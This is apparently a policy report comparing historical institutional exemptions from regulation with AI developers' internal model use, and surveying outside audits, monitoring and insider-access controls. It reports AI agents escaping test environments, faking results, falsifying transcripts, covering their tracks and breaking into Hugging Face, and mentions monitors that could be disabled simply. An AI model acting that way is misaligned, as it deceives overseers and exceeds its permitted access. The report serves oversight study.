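Barney Hayhoe, the health minister who introduced the bill, did not expect many prosecutions. He said in the debate that inspectors spend most of their time giving advice, which usually does more for standards than going to court (Hansard, 1986). Prosecution was a last resort. Under the Act, inspectors could still advise hospitals, but a hospital that ignored the advice now risked a criminal case.

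The annual number of salmonella outbreaks in NHS hospitals roughly halved at about this time. A written answer in Hansard (1984) gives between 15 and 26 outbreaks a year in England and Wales from 1979 to 1983, an average of 22. A later answer in Hansard (1990) gives 19 for 1986, the last full year of immunity, then 11 in each of the next two years and a provisional 9 in 1989.

The Act may not deserve much of the credit. Most hospital outbreaks spread from person to person, which cleaner kitchens do little to prevent. *A hospital outbreak of salmonella food poisoning due to inadequate deepfat frying* reports that investigators attributed only 57 of 248 outbreaks between 1978 and 1987 to food, although they had no information on the source of another 107. Hospitals also got new general managers and stricter guidance in the same period. At Stanley Royd, the health authority had improved the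 kitchen substantially by March 1986, almost a year before anyone could have prosecuted the authority. The inquiry and the publicity are more likely than the Act to have prompted those improvements.

Health authorities' spending is more direct evidence. In July 1987, five months after the Act took effect, the government said in Hansard (1987) that it knew of several authorities that had changed their spending priorities and building programmes in response. It declined to study the effects any further. For ten years, the authorities had had official guidance to run their kitchens as if the law already applied to them. An authority that had followed this guidance would have had little reason to change its budget when the law did apply.

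## What reversed these exemptions, and does the comparison with AI developers hold?

Congress, the House of Commons, the American nuclear weapons plants and Britain's NHS hospitals each lost part of an exemption from rules that others had to obey. In all four cases, outsiders obtained evidence of what was happening inside, and someone the institution did not control had the power to act on it, though no single kind of event explains all the reversals.

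| | Congress | House of Commons | Weapons plants | NHS hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justification | Separation of powers | MPs' privacy; Parliament's control of its own affairs | National defence and secrecy | Crown immunity, with official guidance in place of law |
| Trigger | The 1994 elections | A court ruling in 2008 and a leak in 2009 | Mercury pollution and a lawsuit, 1983–84 | A fatal outbreak in 1984 and an inquiry report in 1986 |
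| Who forced the change | Constituents, reformers in Congress and a new Republican majority | Journalists, judges and angry voters | Environmental groups, states, a federal judge and later Congress | Inspectors, unions, doctors and the House of Lords |
| New rule | Twelve federal workplace laws apply | An outside body writes the expenses rules and publishes MPs' spending | Hazardous waste law applies, including fines | Food hygiene and workplace safety law apply |
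| Enforcer | An office inside the legislative branch, then the federal courts | The Independent Parliamentary Standards Authority | The Environmental Protection Agency and the states | Council inspectors and the Health and Safety Executive |
| Still exempt | Congress, from freedom of information law | MPs' wider conduct, which the House still polices | Nuclear and worker safety at most sites | Other Crown premises, such as prisons |

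### Which causes appear in every case?

Visible harm did much to end the hospitals' immunity. The MP Frank Dobson said the government would have proposed none of the changes without the outbreak at Stanley Royd hospital (Hansard). But 19 deaths were not enough on their own. In November 1985, more than a year after the outbreak, the health minister told MPs that he had "no immediate plans" to remove the immunity, although he was considering removing it for food hygiene (Hansard, 1985). The government announced legislation only after the inquiry had published its report, and by then bad publicity had already weakened its position. One MP recalled a letter to a local newspaper that suggested renaming the Royal Free the "Cockroach Free hospital" (Hansard).

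Pollution had a similar effect on the weapons plants. *Regulation of DOE Nuclear Facilities* (DiNunno, 2002) attributes the loss of trust in the Department of Energy to closer scrutiny of its reactors after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island and to the discovery of contaminated sites in the 1980s. Congress had no comparable disaster, and MPs' expense claims cost money but caused no injuries.

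A leak was decisive only in the case of the Commons. In the other cases, much of the evidence came from complaints and ordinary inspections, such as those of congressional offices and hospital kitchens. A trade union sent the Health and Safety Executive eight cases of alleged danger at work. The Executive substantiated five and said it would have prosecuted four of those without Crown immunity. Such findings were persuasive because they showed whether each institution met the rule it was avoiding.

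Court rulings brought the plants under hazardous waste law and opened MPs' claims to the public, but changed little in Congress and nothing at the hospitals. In both successful lawsuits, judges enforced a statute that already covered the institution. Even so, the Commons might have avoided disclosure. Point of Order's *More on the British FOIA and the House of Commons* (2009) notes that a certificate of privilege signed by the Speaker would have been conclusive, but he never signed one.

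A change of political control was decisive in ending Congress's exemptions, but governments already in office passed both British reforms. At the Department of Energy, a change of leadership worked against reform. In the 1990s, Secretary Hazel O'Leary wanted to end the Department's remaining self-regulation, but DiNunno points out that none of the next four secretaries followed through.

Congress faced the most pressure from people already under the rules, as employers wanted legislators to share their burdens. This kind of pressure also contributed to the anger at MPs. The Committee on Standards in Public Life thought the public resented facing restrictions at work that did not apply in the same way to MPs. Café owners and private reactor operators do not seem to have led the campaigns against the hospitals and the plants. Most of those campaigners either faced danger themselves or had the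 job of enforcing the rules.

In all four cases, the institution also already had an internal or voluntary substitute for the law, and it had worked badly. Congress had its complaints office, the Commons had its yearly totals, the weapons plants had the Department of Energy's own directives, and the hospitals had their official guidance. In 1995 a committee that the Department of Energy had set up concluded that "self-regulation has failed". According to GAO, the committee also found that the Department had used secrecy to deflect public scrutiny.

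### The European Union's rules for its own institutions

The European Union brought its own institutions under data protection law without a scandal forcing it to. Its 1995 directive on personal data set rules for the member states. According to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), a treaty article then applied the EU's data protection laws to its own institutions from 1 January 1999 and required an independent body to supervise them. The regulation that put this into effect, published on EUR-Lex, states that a full system of protection needs penalties for offenders as well as rights for individuals.

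The same division exists today. According to EU Monitor, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs companies and national authorities but not EU institutions, which are subject to a separate but closely aligned law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2018/1725* (2018).

In May 2021 the supervisor began investigating how the European Commission, which had proposed the GDPR, used Microsoft 365. The EDPS's *European Commission's use of Microsoft 365 infringes data protection law* (2024) reported that the Commission had not specified clearly enough what personal data Microsoft could collect or why, and had not ensured equivalent protection for data that left Europe. The supervisor reprimanded the Commission and ordered it to bring its use of the software within the law and to stop sending data to countries whose protections the EU had not recognised as adequate.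 It gave the Commission nine months to comply, partly to avoid disrupting the Commission's public work.

In May 2024 the Commission asked the EU's courts to annul the decision, and Microsoft brought its own case, as heise online's *Microsoft 365* reported. But the Commission also renegotiated its contract with Microsoft and changed how the software handled data. In July 2025 the supervisor found that the Commission had remedied the infringements. Wiewiórowski (2025), in *Closure of enforcement proceedings in the Commission's use of Microsoft 365*, told the Commission that it now controlled its use of the software, though some measures were only scheduled. Data may still go to certain countries without adequate protection, in exceptional cases and for important reasons of public interest.

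EDPS's *European Commission brings use of Microsoft 365 into compliance with data protection* (2025) adds that closing the case did not confirm that the Commission complied with the rest of the regulation. PPC Land's more critical *Microsoft gets EU hall pass despite admitting it can't protect European data* notes that both court challenges were still running after the case closed.

The supervisor therefore changed what the Commission did, though this took more than four years from the start of the investigation. The institutions had not volunteered for supervision; the member states required it in the treaty. Their own public authorities already had to follow the 1995 directive, which may have made them less willing to exempt the EU institutions. The case shows that an exemption can be reversed without a scandal when a higher authority is ready to act, but it offers little evidence about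 how to persuade a reluctant one.

### Exemptions that survived

These reversed exemptions are easier to find than ones that lasted, because the reversals happened in public and produced judgments, inquiry reports and new laws. The features the four cases share may be just as common among exemptions that lasted, so a fair test has to include those too.

Nuclear safety at the weapons plants is the most useful of these cases. The Department of Energy kept regulating itself even though its own advisers had condemned the practice and its leaders had promised to end it. The trial of outside regulation in the late 1990s was a weak test. According to GAO, the first three sites had none of the reactors, weapons plants or heavily contaminated facilities that had prompted the push for outside regulation.

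There was a serious case for leaving the Department in charge. DiNunno, a former member of the board that advises the Department on nuclear safety, argued that the Department's safety record had improved greatly in the 1990s and that its radiation rules had the same basis as those for commercial reactors. He also feared that opponents of nuclear weapons would use licensing hearings to obstruct the programme. The board warned in DNFSB (1998) that delays from outside regulation could harm national security. Both had some interest in defending the existing arrangement, since the board was Congress's alternative to a regulator, but the risk of delay was real.

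The Secretary of Energy is still both "operator and regulator" of the defence sites, according to *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (Sosson, 2026). The board has good access, with inspectors based at five sites and more than 3,000 documents a year from the Department. Its position is less secure. *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk* (Shetty, 2025) reports that by late October 2025 it had one member instead of five. The Spokesman-Review reported a warning from Congress's auditors that, after a year without at least three members, the board could offer only nonbinding advice and would lose the power to issue the formal recommendations that the Secretary must answer.

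Shortly before its membership fell to one, the board criticised the Department for putting new production capacity ahead of safety improvements at a plutonium plant in Los Alamos. Critics of self-regulation had complained about this conflict of interest for decades, and the board could only point it out.

Other exemptions have survived scandals too. Senator Grassley argued in 1998 that federal judges should have to obey the same law. He has since told Roll Call that the judiciary can police itself, despite recent controversy over gifts to Supreme Court justices. Kelly contrasts the Commons' rapid reform of expenses in 2009 with its much slower response to allegations of bullying and sexual harassment from 2017, and suggests that weaker media interest may partly explain the delay.

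Evidence of failure therefore does not reliably end an exemption. Someone with authority over the institution also has to want to act, and may lose interest once the publicity fades.

### Where AI developers are similar and where they differ

AI developers do not make the law, so they are less like Congress than like the Department of Energy, which writes safety rules for its own plants. This should make reform easier, because a legislature can restrict a developer without its consent, whereas Congress had to vote to restrict itself. A company also has no equivalent of the separation of powers to protect it from outside regulation.

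A bigger problem for the comparison is that internal and public use of AI are often different activities. A hospital kitchen does much the same work as a café kitchen, so the same hygiene rules suit both. But filters that suit customers can make a developer's safety tests impossible. The historical cases therefore support holding both uses to the same standard of risk more than they support applying identical rules.

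They also suggest that whoever wants an exemption should have to justify it. The Committee on Standards in Public Life recommended treating MPs like other citizens on expenses and requiring that any departure be explicitly justified. The judge in the Y-12 case took a similar approach to the Department of Energy's secrecy claims. Applied to AI, this principle would require a developer to show why a particular safeguard would prevent a particular test. Citing the general needs of research would not be enough.

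Competition makes the comparison less reassuring. A hospital could clean its kitchen without risking its place to a rival. Stix and colleagues argue that AI companies face a "winner takes all" contest, because the company with the best model can use it to automate research and extend its lead. They expect companies to have more and more reason to keep their best models to themselves. A developer that restricts its own internal use therefore gives up more than the hospitals did, so voluntary restraint is likely to be weaker.

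Competition could also create support for a law. A company that accepts limits has a reason to want its rivals to face them too, much as employers wanted Congress to obey workplace law. Anthropic's chief executive has proposed one such limit, a legal waiting period. But governments compete as well, and the fear of delay that kept nuclear safety under the Department of Energy's control applies just as easily to AI. A government that wanted faster development could also leave even a legally independent regulator's posts empty, as happened to the nuclear safety board.

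Harm from internal model use may also be harder to see. Food poisoning made hundreds of people ill within a short time, in a place where doctors could count them. The Department of Energy took decades to admit the mercury losses at Y-12. The Hugging Face break-in had an outside victim, which noticed it. If a model secretly weakened the safety training of its successor, nobody outside the company would have an obvious reason to complain. Stix and colleagues warn that outsiders cannot confidently judge from public evidence how a company uses its internal models or what risks they pose.

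They also describe dangers that could be too large to serve as a lesson, such as a company losing control of a model that is carrying out AI research. This is a forecast, and the incidents of 2026 suggest that smaller failures may come first. But smaller failures help only if someone acts on them, and Stanley Royd kept its immunity after two earlier outbreaks.

The slow pace of these reforms is a further problem. Inspectors gained the power to prosecute hospitals almost two and a half years after the fatal outbreak, and MPs' detailed claims took about four years to reach the public. Within four months of its staff first using Mythos Preview, Anthropic released a model that matched it. A rule that followed a scandal at that pace would arrive after several more generations of models.

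The EU's approach is more useful here because it had rules and a supervisor in place before the Commission broke the rules. Stix and colleagues look for similar precedents in industries that handle dangerous pathogens, new chemicals and pesticides. Common features include risk assessments, disclosure of safety-critical information to selected parties, and limits on access and use inside the organisation.

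## How much can outsiders see and check inside a developer?

Most of what the public knows about internal use comes from the developers. Outsiders can read what a company publishes, receive its confidential reports, test its models through an interface, examine its records and question its staff, work inside the company, or use legal powers to demand evidence. Each of these generally lets them check more than the one before. METR, the nonprofit that helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, has used most of the voluntary kinds of access, and its reviews are the best evidence of what each can establish.

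### What a company publishes or files

Readers of a published report can check a developer's claims against each other and against its earlier promises. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers unreleased models and has an appendix on how the company monitors internal use. Anthropic argues there that misalignment that is known, or appears only in certain contexts, is more likely to cause a catastrophe through internal use than through outside use.

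Readers can't check the figures a developer reports about its internal monitoring. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an automated monitor reads roughly half of the text that Anthropic's agents process, and about 50 agent runs a week go to researchers for manual review. An outsider can question whether 50 is enough, but can't tell whether the monitor picked the right runs.

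A published policy is also useful for checking a developer only if it contains firm commitments. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) reports a complaint by Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, that the company's "frontier compliance framework" has no binding provisions on internal deployment. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the framework as necessary for flexibility. If Calvin is right, an auditor using the framework would find little about internal use to check.

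The confidential summaries that American states require don't include test data. An official can use them to confirm that the company did an assessment and to compare that assessment with later incidents, but can't judge the tests themselves.

### Testing through an interface

An evaluator with interface access sends tasks to a model and studies its answers, much as a customer would. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 this way before the model's June release, using 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had previously evaluated had solved. METR did not have enough hard tasks to find the upper limit of the model's abilities. It judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this judgment partly on extra information from Anthropic.

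By September, METR was relying mainly on such information. To assess Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) used the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, Anthropic's answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with an Anthropic employee. It supplemented these with ten business days of interface access. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text.

Outsiders who test a model through its interface can check a claim that it lacks a dangerous ability, at least until the model becomes too capable for the tests to rule that ability out. They can't tell from these tests what permissions staff give the model, how closely anyone monitors it, or whether staff are already using a stronger model.

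### METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report

On 20 October, three METR researchers assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They worked only from the private version of Anthropic's August risk report and called their review relatively lightweight. They could judge whether Anthropic's evidence supported its conclusion, but not whether the evidence was complete.

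The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on trust in Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

The agreement is therefore less reassuring than it sounds, because limited capability keeps models safe only temporarily. Anthropic can't assume that its next model will be limited enough to be safe.

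The private report contained examples, left out of the public one, that led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. According to rud.is, Anthropic did acknowledge in the public version that monitoring missed some agent use and could be disabled in simple ways. It withheld the specific weaknesses to keep them out of search indexes and training data, where a future model might learn about them. That is a sensible precaution, but it left even careful public readers with too favourable a view of the monitoring. The examples did not overturn the conclusion that risk was low, because that conclusion depended mostly on what the models could not yet do.

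Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers made minor changes after its feedback but kept their conclusions. A veto right still makes published reviews hard to interpret as a group, because the public might never hear of a review that a company blocked.

### Records, staff and live systems

Other METR reviews drew on more than a finished report. When METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's first report on sabotage by its models, it saw the internal evidence Anthropic had used to decide that Claude Opus 4 fell below one of the company's danger thresholds. METR also asked Anthropic to complete a checklist confirming the assumptions its argument relied on, but could not publish the answers. For a similar review the following March, METR (2026) read five passages missing from the public version of the report and received answers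 to more than two dozen questions.

Access to non-public material can help reviewers find a weak argument. METR's reviewers read such material for *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) and did not think Anthropic's February report adequately supported its conclusion that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. But reviewers who rely on answers from staff are still trusting the company. METR acknowledged in 2025 that its practices at the time would not have held up against a developer trying to game the review.

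Outsiders can check a safeguard better by attacking it than by reading the developer's description of it. A METR employee spent three weeks in February and March trying to get past some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems, and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had done the same at OpenAI, with similar results. The companies' descriptions of their monitoring would probably not have revealed these flaws.

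Outsiders can also look for incidents that companies have not announced. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, and to private information about them, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR studied the risks from agents working inside the companies without waiting for a model release. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, including escaping test environments, faking results and trying to cover their tracks. METR could disclose only what the companies approved.

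Even a request for records can be useful. Anthropic's first search for break-ins by its models covered roughly 141,000 transcripts, the logs of what the models did. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that, while gathering material for METR, the company found the transcripts its search had missed, one of which revealed the fourth incident.

### Six days at OpenAI

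After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI let three outsiders examine its records: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. It originally planned a two-day visit at the end of July. According to their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI invited them back twice in August, for six days in all, after they questioned how it had assembled the data and pointed out gaps.

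In the extra days, the investigators corrected at least one significant misunderstanding. Many of the agents' messages mentioned "PHASEONE", which the investigators first took for a stage in one of the agents' joint projects. On the third visit they learned that it was an agent's name. The name usually referred to an agent that had given hundreds of assignments to others, so if the investigation had ended on schedule, the investigators could have misdescribed how the agents organised themselves.

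The team still had too little time to read all of its roughly 1,300 extremely long transcripts, and it handed much of the analysis to AI agents that it described as often unreliable. The agents under investigation had also falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts the team evaluated, though only on a small scale. One reader of the investigators' summary on LessWrong objected that a model responsible for some of the misconduct had helped to analyse it, and argued that this method would fail badly if the models were really conspiring.

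OpenAI's limits on scope mattered more than the shortage of time. The agreed period began on 26 June, but almost all the transcripts the team read dated from 7 July or later. The terms excluded the earlier incidents in training, the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's investigation and planned fixes. As a result, the investigators could explain in detail how agents had cheated and why they attacked Hugging Face, but could not say why staff had let the test continue after June's security alert or whether OpenAI's new rules would prevent another attack.

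They did not see OpenAI's report before publication either, so they did not check its estimates of how well customer safeguards would have worked. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company brought in outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings.

OpenAI could also redact any non-public information. The team's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, citing intellectual property. The team paraphrased some of the others. It reported no important redactions beyond those noted in the text.

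### Evaluators inside Anthropic

In September Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company followed its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun receiving this access. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting company Accenture. It was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

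EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR's six-member team company equipment and a workspace. The team's permissions nearly match those of Anthropic's own risk assessment team, according to a Japanese news report by Akinai Kanehiro (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) notes that the METR team can publish its conclusions without a company veto, but Anthropic can require it to remove certain sensitive information.

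Anthropic's criteria for independence bar evaluators from owning shares in the company they assess or depending on it financially. METR's standard policy is to take no payment from a company for an independent assessment, but it accepts free use of models. It used about $400,000 worth of model access at OpenAI. METR raised about $71 million in funding commitments in the six months to August 2026.

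Evaluators with this access can check claims about daily practice, such as whether staff follow the rules for a new model, whether monitoring covers the systems it should, and whether managers act on an alert. They don't have to wait for a company to write a report or admit to an incident. But Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, told TechCrunch that evaluators need expertise and tests that others can repeat, as well as access.

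On 5 November, in an early test of what it could publish, METR released two documents based on a high-access assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The threshold comes from Anthropic's own framework, so a judgement about whether a model has crossed it can determine which precautions the company must take.

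### The White House Accord

The federal government has so far relied largely on voluntary cooperation. After an executive order of 2 June, the White House worked with developers on a framework for vetting models before release. Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported in August that the government would share the details only with a select group of companies. In a letter released by ARI (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups asked the president to publish the framework. Because it was secret, outsiders could not use it to learn what participating companies had agreed to show the government.

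On 29 September Anthropic and other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging, among other things, to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Critics can hold the companies to this public commitment, and Anthropic cited it when it announced METR's new access. But the Accord has no penalties, so a signatory might be embarrassed but would not be fined if it chose a friendly evaluator or gave a good one very little to look at.

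### Evidence by compulsion

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, does not need a company's consent to investigate it. In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation it had begun that summer. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported that later that month the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and sent similar demands to people at other AI companies.

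With a subpoena, an investigator can get material that a company would not volunteer, such as messages between managers after an alert, and compare it with what the company told the public. OpenAI's terms barred METR and Redwood from examining how it handled the incident. The company can't impose such terms on the FTC, but it can challenge an FTC demand in court.

The agency's powers are also limited. It is using its authority over unfair or deceptive business practices, which is better suited to misleading statements to customers than to dangerous experiments with a model that has no customers. Its lawyers will need technical help to interpret what they collect. Such investigations also usually begin after something has gone wrong, whereas an embedded evaluator can raise a problem beforehand.

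The FTC could strengthen the voluntary system, because a company that publicly promises outside evaluation and doesn't provide it might be deceiving its customers. That would depend on the wording of the promise and on whether customers relied on it, so FTC enforcement is no substitute for a duty to admit auditors.

### What internal audit would add

Many large companies have an internal audit team that checks whether the company's controls work and reports to the board of directors instead of to the managers it is checking. At an AI developer, this team could compare the permissions that agents have with those they should have, or trace what happened to a sample of security alerts. Because the auditors are employees, they could see trade secrets without the negotiations over redaction that slow outside reviews.

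OpenAI missed warnings before the Hugging Face break-in. An audit team that had to follow up unexplained alerts and could report directly to the board might have connected the agents' notes in May with the security alert in June, but only if it had been given the logs.

Internal reviewers can also make outside audits better. Before METR reviewed Anthropic's first sabotage report, the company's Alignment Stress-Testing Team had written its own review, and METR received the unredacted draft. An outsider who can read an internal critique knows where to look and can see whether managers answered it. But internal audit alone can't reassure the public, because the company still employs the auditors and decides whether anyone outside sees their findings. Congress had similar control when its members sat on the panels that heard staff complaints.

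### What should developers disclose about internal use?

Researchers agree more about what developers should disclose than about when and to whom. For example, both Stix and colleagues and Maheshwari and colleagues want developers to report on the risks of internal use. Kwon and Casper's account of how internal and external systems differ suggests that these reports would need to include details that benchmark scores don't provide, such as which safeguards are off, what the model can access, who can change its instructions, and what work it does.

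METR has proposed further disclosures for developers to make after an incident. The day before its investigators arrived at OpenAI, it published the questions it thinks an outside investigation should answer. According to The Decoder's summary, these include which models were involved, under what conditions the incident occurred and which safeguards were active. METR also wants independent investigators to look for the root cause. OpenAI's terms allowed a good account of what the agents did, but excluded much of the evidence about causes, including the earlier incidents in training.

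### Trade secrets, security and independence

Developers object that openness would help their competitors. Anthropic argues that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or would be useful to malicious actors. It proposes instead to show evaluators the evidence and let them publish reasoned conclusions. METR's November assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), tested that compromise. The evaluators report that they could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

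METR negotiated the right to disclose whether Anthropic used its redaction powers and whether any findings depended heavily on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know what kind of evidence is missing but can't judge it themselves, which matters because much of it, as METR acknowledges, had more than one plausible interpretation.

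The need for secrecy does not justify every difference between a public and a private report. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that Anthropic publicly reported that AI had sped up its research by less than twofold. In the private version, the company's central estimate was just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from one of the company's leading indicators that research was going 1.97 times as fast, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. That wording would have given competitors almost no extra information.

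The security objection to outside access is that each outsider is another possible way in for thieves. In 2026, attackers stole a METR key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. Evaluators can reduce the risk by working on a developer's premises and equipment, because they then have less need to copy secrets onto their own systems. America's nuclear safety board shows that outsiders with security clearances can inspect far more sensitive sites.

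Independence is the hardest of the three problems. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff and is too close to Anthropic, which can revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to stop assessing Anthropic if it were held to the rules for financial auditors.

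METR has shown some independence from the companies it assesses. It takes no payment for its assessments, and has publicly called one Anthropic risk report inadequate and said another did not support its conclusion. But it still depends on companies for access. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that, while drafting their report and negotiating redactions at OpenAI, they were aware that it might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future. This affected some of their judgement calls, although they stand by their claims and conclusions.

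A legal right of access would remove that pressure. Illinois will give auditors such a right from 2028, but developers will choose and hire their own auditors, so an auditor could still lose a client by being too strict. *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a discussion draft in Congress, defines an audit of a frontier developer as a review by a licensed outside organisation. Licensing could make auditors answerable to someone other than their clients, if the licensing body was willing to revoke the licences of auditors that were too lenient.

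## How can staff access to unreleased models be controlled?

A developer's access controls determine what each member of staff can do with its unreleased models. These controls are meant to reduce insider risk, the danger that someone with authorised access steals, leaks or misuses a model. An employee or contractor might copy the model's weights, give outsiders access to it, or misuse a version that has fewer safeguards. Leaders or a small group within the company might also use its models to gain power. Ordinary security controls can reduce theft and misuse, but they are much weaker against leaders, who can usually change them.

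### Stolen weights and missing safeguards

A company can't undo the theft of model weights, because whoever has a copy can keep running it and train it to stop refusing requests. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA model, and within about a week someone posted them on a public forum. Staff can also steal the methods behind a model. In 2024 American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with taking more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI technology while secretly working with Chinese companies. A jury convicted Ding in January 2026.

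Theft matters more when a developer keeps its best model to itself. Anthropic's August risk report disclosed "Model 2", which is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and has no planned release. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that the theft of Model 2 would be extremely bad, and criticised Anthropic for still treating nation-state attacks as outside the scope of its security.

Staff can misuse a developer's internal models without stealing them, and many of these models are more dangerous than the public version. *Closing the AI Security Gap* lists helpful-only versions, versions trained to bring out as much dangerous ability as possible, and versions trained to misbehave so that researchers can study them. A small team may also adapt a released model for an experiment and never run the company's safety tests on the new version. The essay therefore recommends that developers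 keep an inventory of all their internal versions and automatically identify those that need full testing.

### How outsiders reached Mythos Preview

On 21 April 2026, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview since 7 April, the day Anthropic announced that it would give the model only to selected organisations. The users supported their account with screenshots and a live demonstration, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

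One member of the group that accessed Anthropic's Mythos model worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and the group reportedly used that person's credentials. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) explains that the group guessed the model's location from Anthropic's past practices, which it had learned about from data hackers took from Mercor, an AI training startup. Bloomberg's source said the group had not used the model for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it had no indication that the activity had gone beyond the contractor's environment.

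Anthropic's August risk report probably describes the same case. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), an outsider told the company in April that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a code that lets software use a model. The flaw had been open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview, which ran without the filters that block dangerous biological requests. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody took model weights or reached customer data. However, Anthropic learned of the problem from the tip and not from its own monitoring, which makes the quick response less reassuring.

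David Lindner, security chief at the software company Contrast Security, told Fortune that a leak was bound to happen once Anthropic had shared the model with about 40 companies, where thousands of people probably had access. But the leak reportedly came through one of Anthropic's own contractors, so sharing the model with fewer companies would not have prevented it.

### Fifty thousand contractors without filters

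The same risk report disclosed a much larger lapse. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological filters did not run on the platforms where contractors help train its models by talking with them and rating them. About 50,000 people had access to the models this way, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. A software flag meant only for internal use had turned off both the filters and the logging.

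Anthropic had relied on outside firms to vet their own workers, and many of the firms could not have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers it plans for. It acknowledged that before April 2026 such an attacker could probably have got a job at one of them. Anthropic had a model check every message people had sent during the period for misuse. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and another 378 came from exercises in which testers deliberately tried to provoke the models. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

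That search is fairly good evidence that nobody used the gap to work on a weapon, although it depends on the model having flagged the right transcripts. But Anthropic concluded that other gaps of this kind were now more likely to exist. It also raised its estimate of the risk its models had posed in February from very low to low.

The lapse happened because Anthropic's systems treated the contractors' work as internal, which gave tens of thousands of people outside the company access to models without the filters applied to its customers. A developer that relaxes safeguards for internal use therefore has to define exactly who counts as internal and check that its software applies that definition.

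### Limiting access and requiring a second approval

A policy of least access gives each person access only to what their job requires, and only while they need it. In October 2024, Anthropic set out non-binding plans for several clearance levels, role-specific permissions, and research tools that would let staff work without direct access to the weights (Anthropic, 2026).

Limiting staff access slows people down when they change projects or investigate something unexpected. It also leaves fewer colleagues who can spot a mistake. Until July 2026, Anthropic had promised to share its unredacted risk reports with all staff who held regular clearance. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now guarantees only that at least 200 employees will receive them, because the company is growing and some of the material is highly sensitive. The same policy relies on employees who have read the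 full report to object if the public version leaves out too much. Sharing the report with fewer people weakens that check, though it also makes a leak less likely.

Requiring a second person's approval stops an employee from accessing a model's weights alone. Anthropic planned in 2024 to end permanent access to its model weights. Employees who needed access would have to give a reason, confirm the request with a physical security device and get a colleague's approval. They would then receive temporary access with as few permissions as possible. OpenAI said in June 2024 that it also required several people to approve access to the storage holding its research models' weights.

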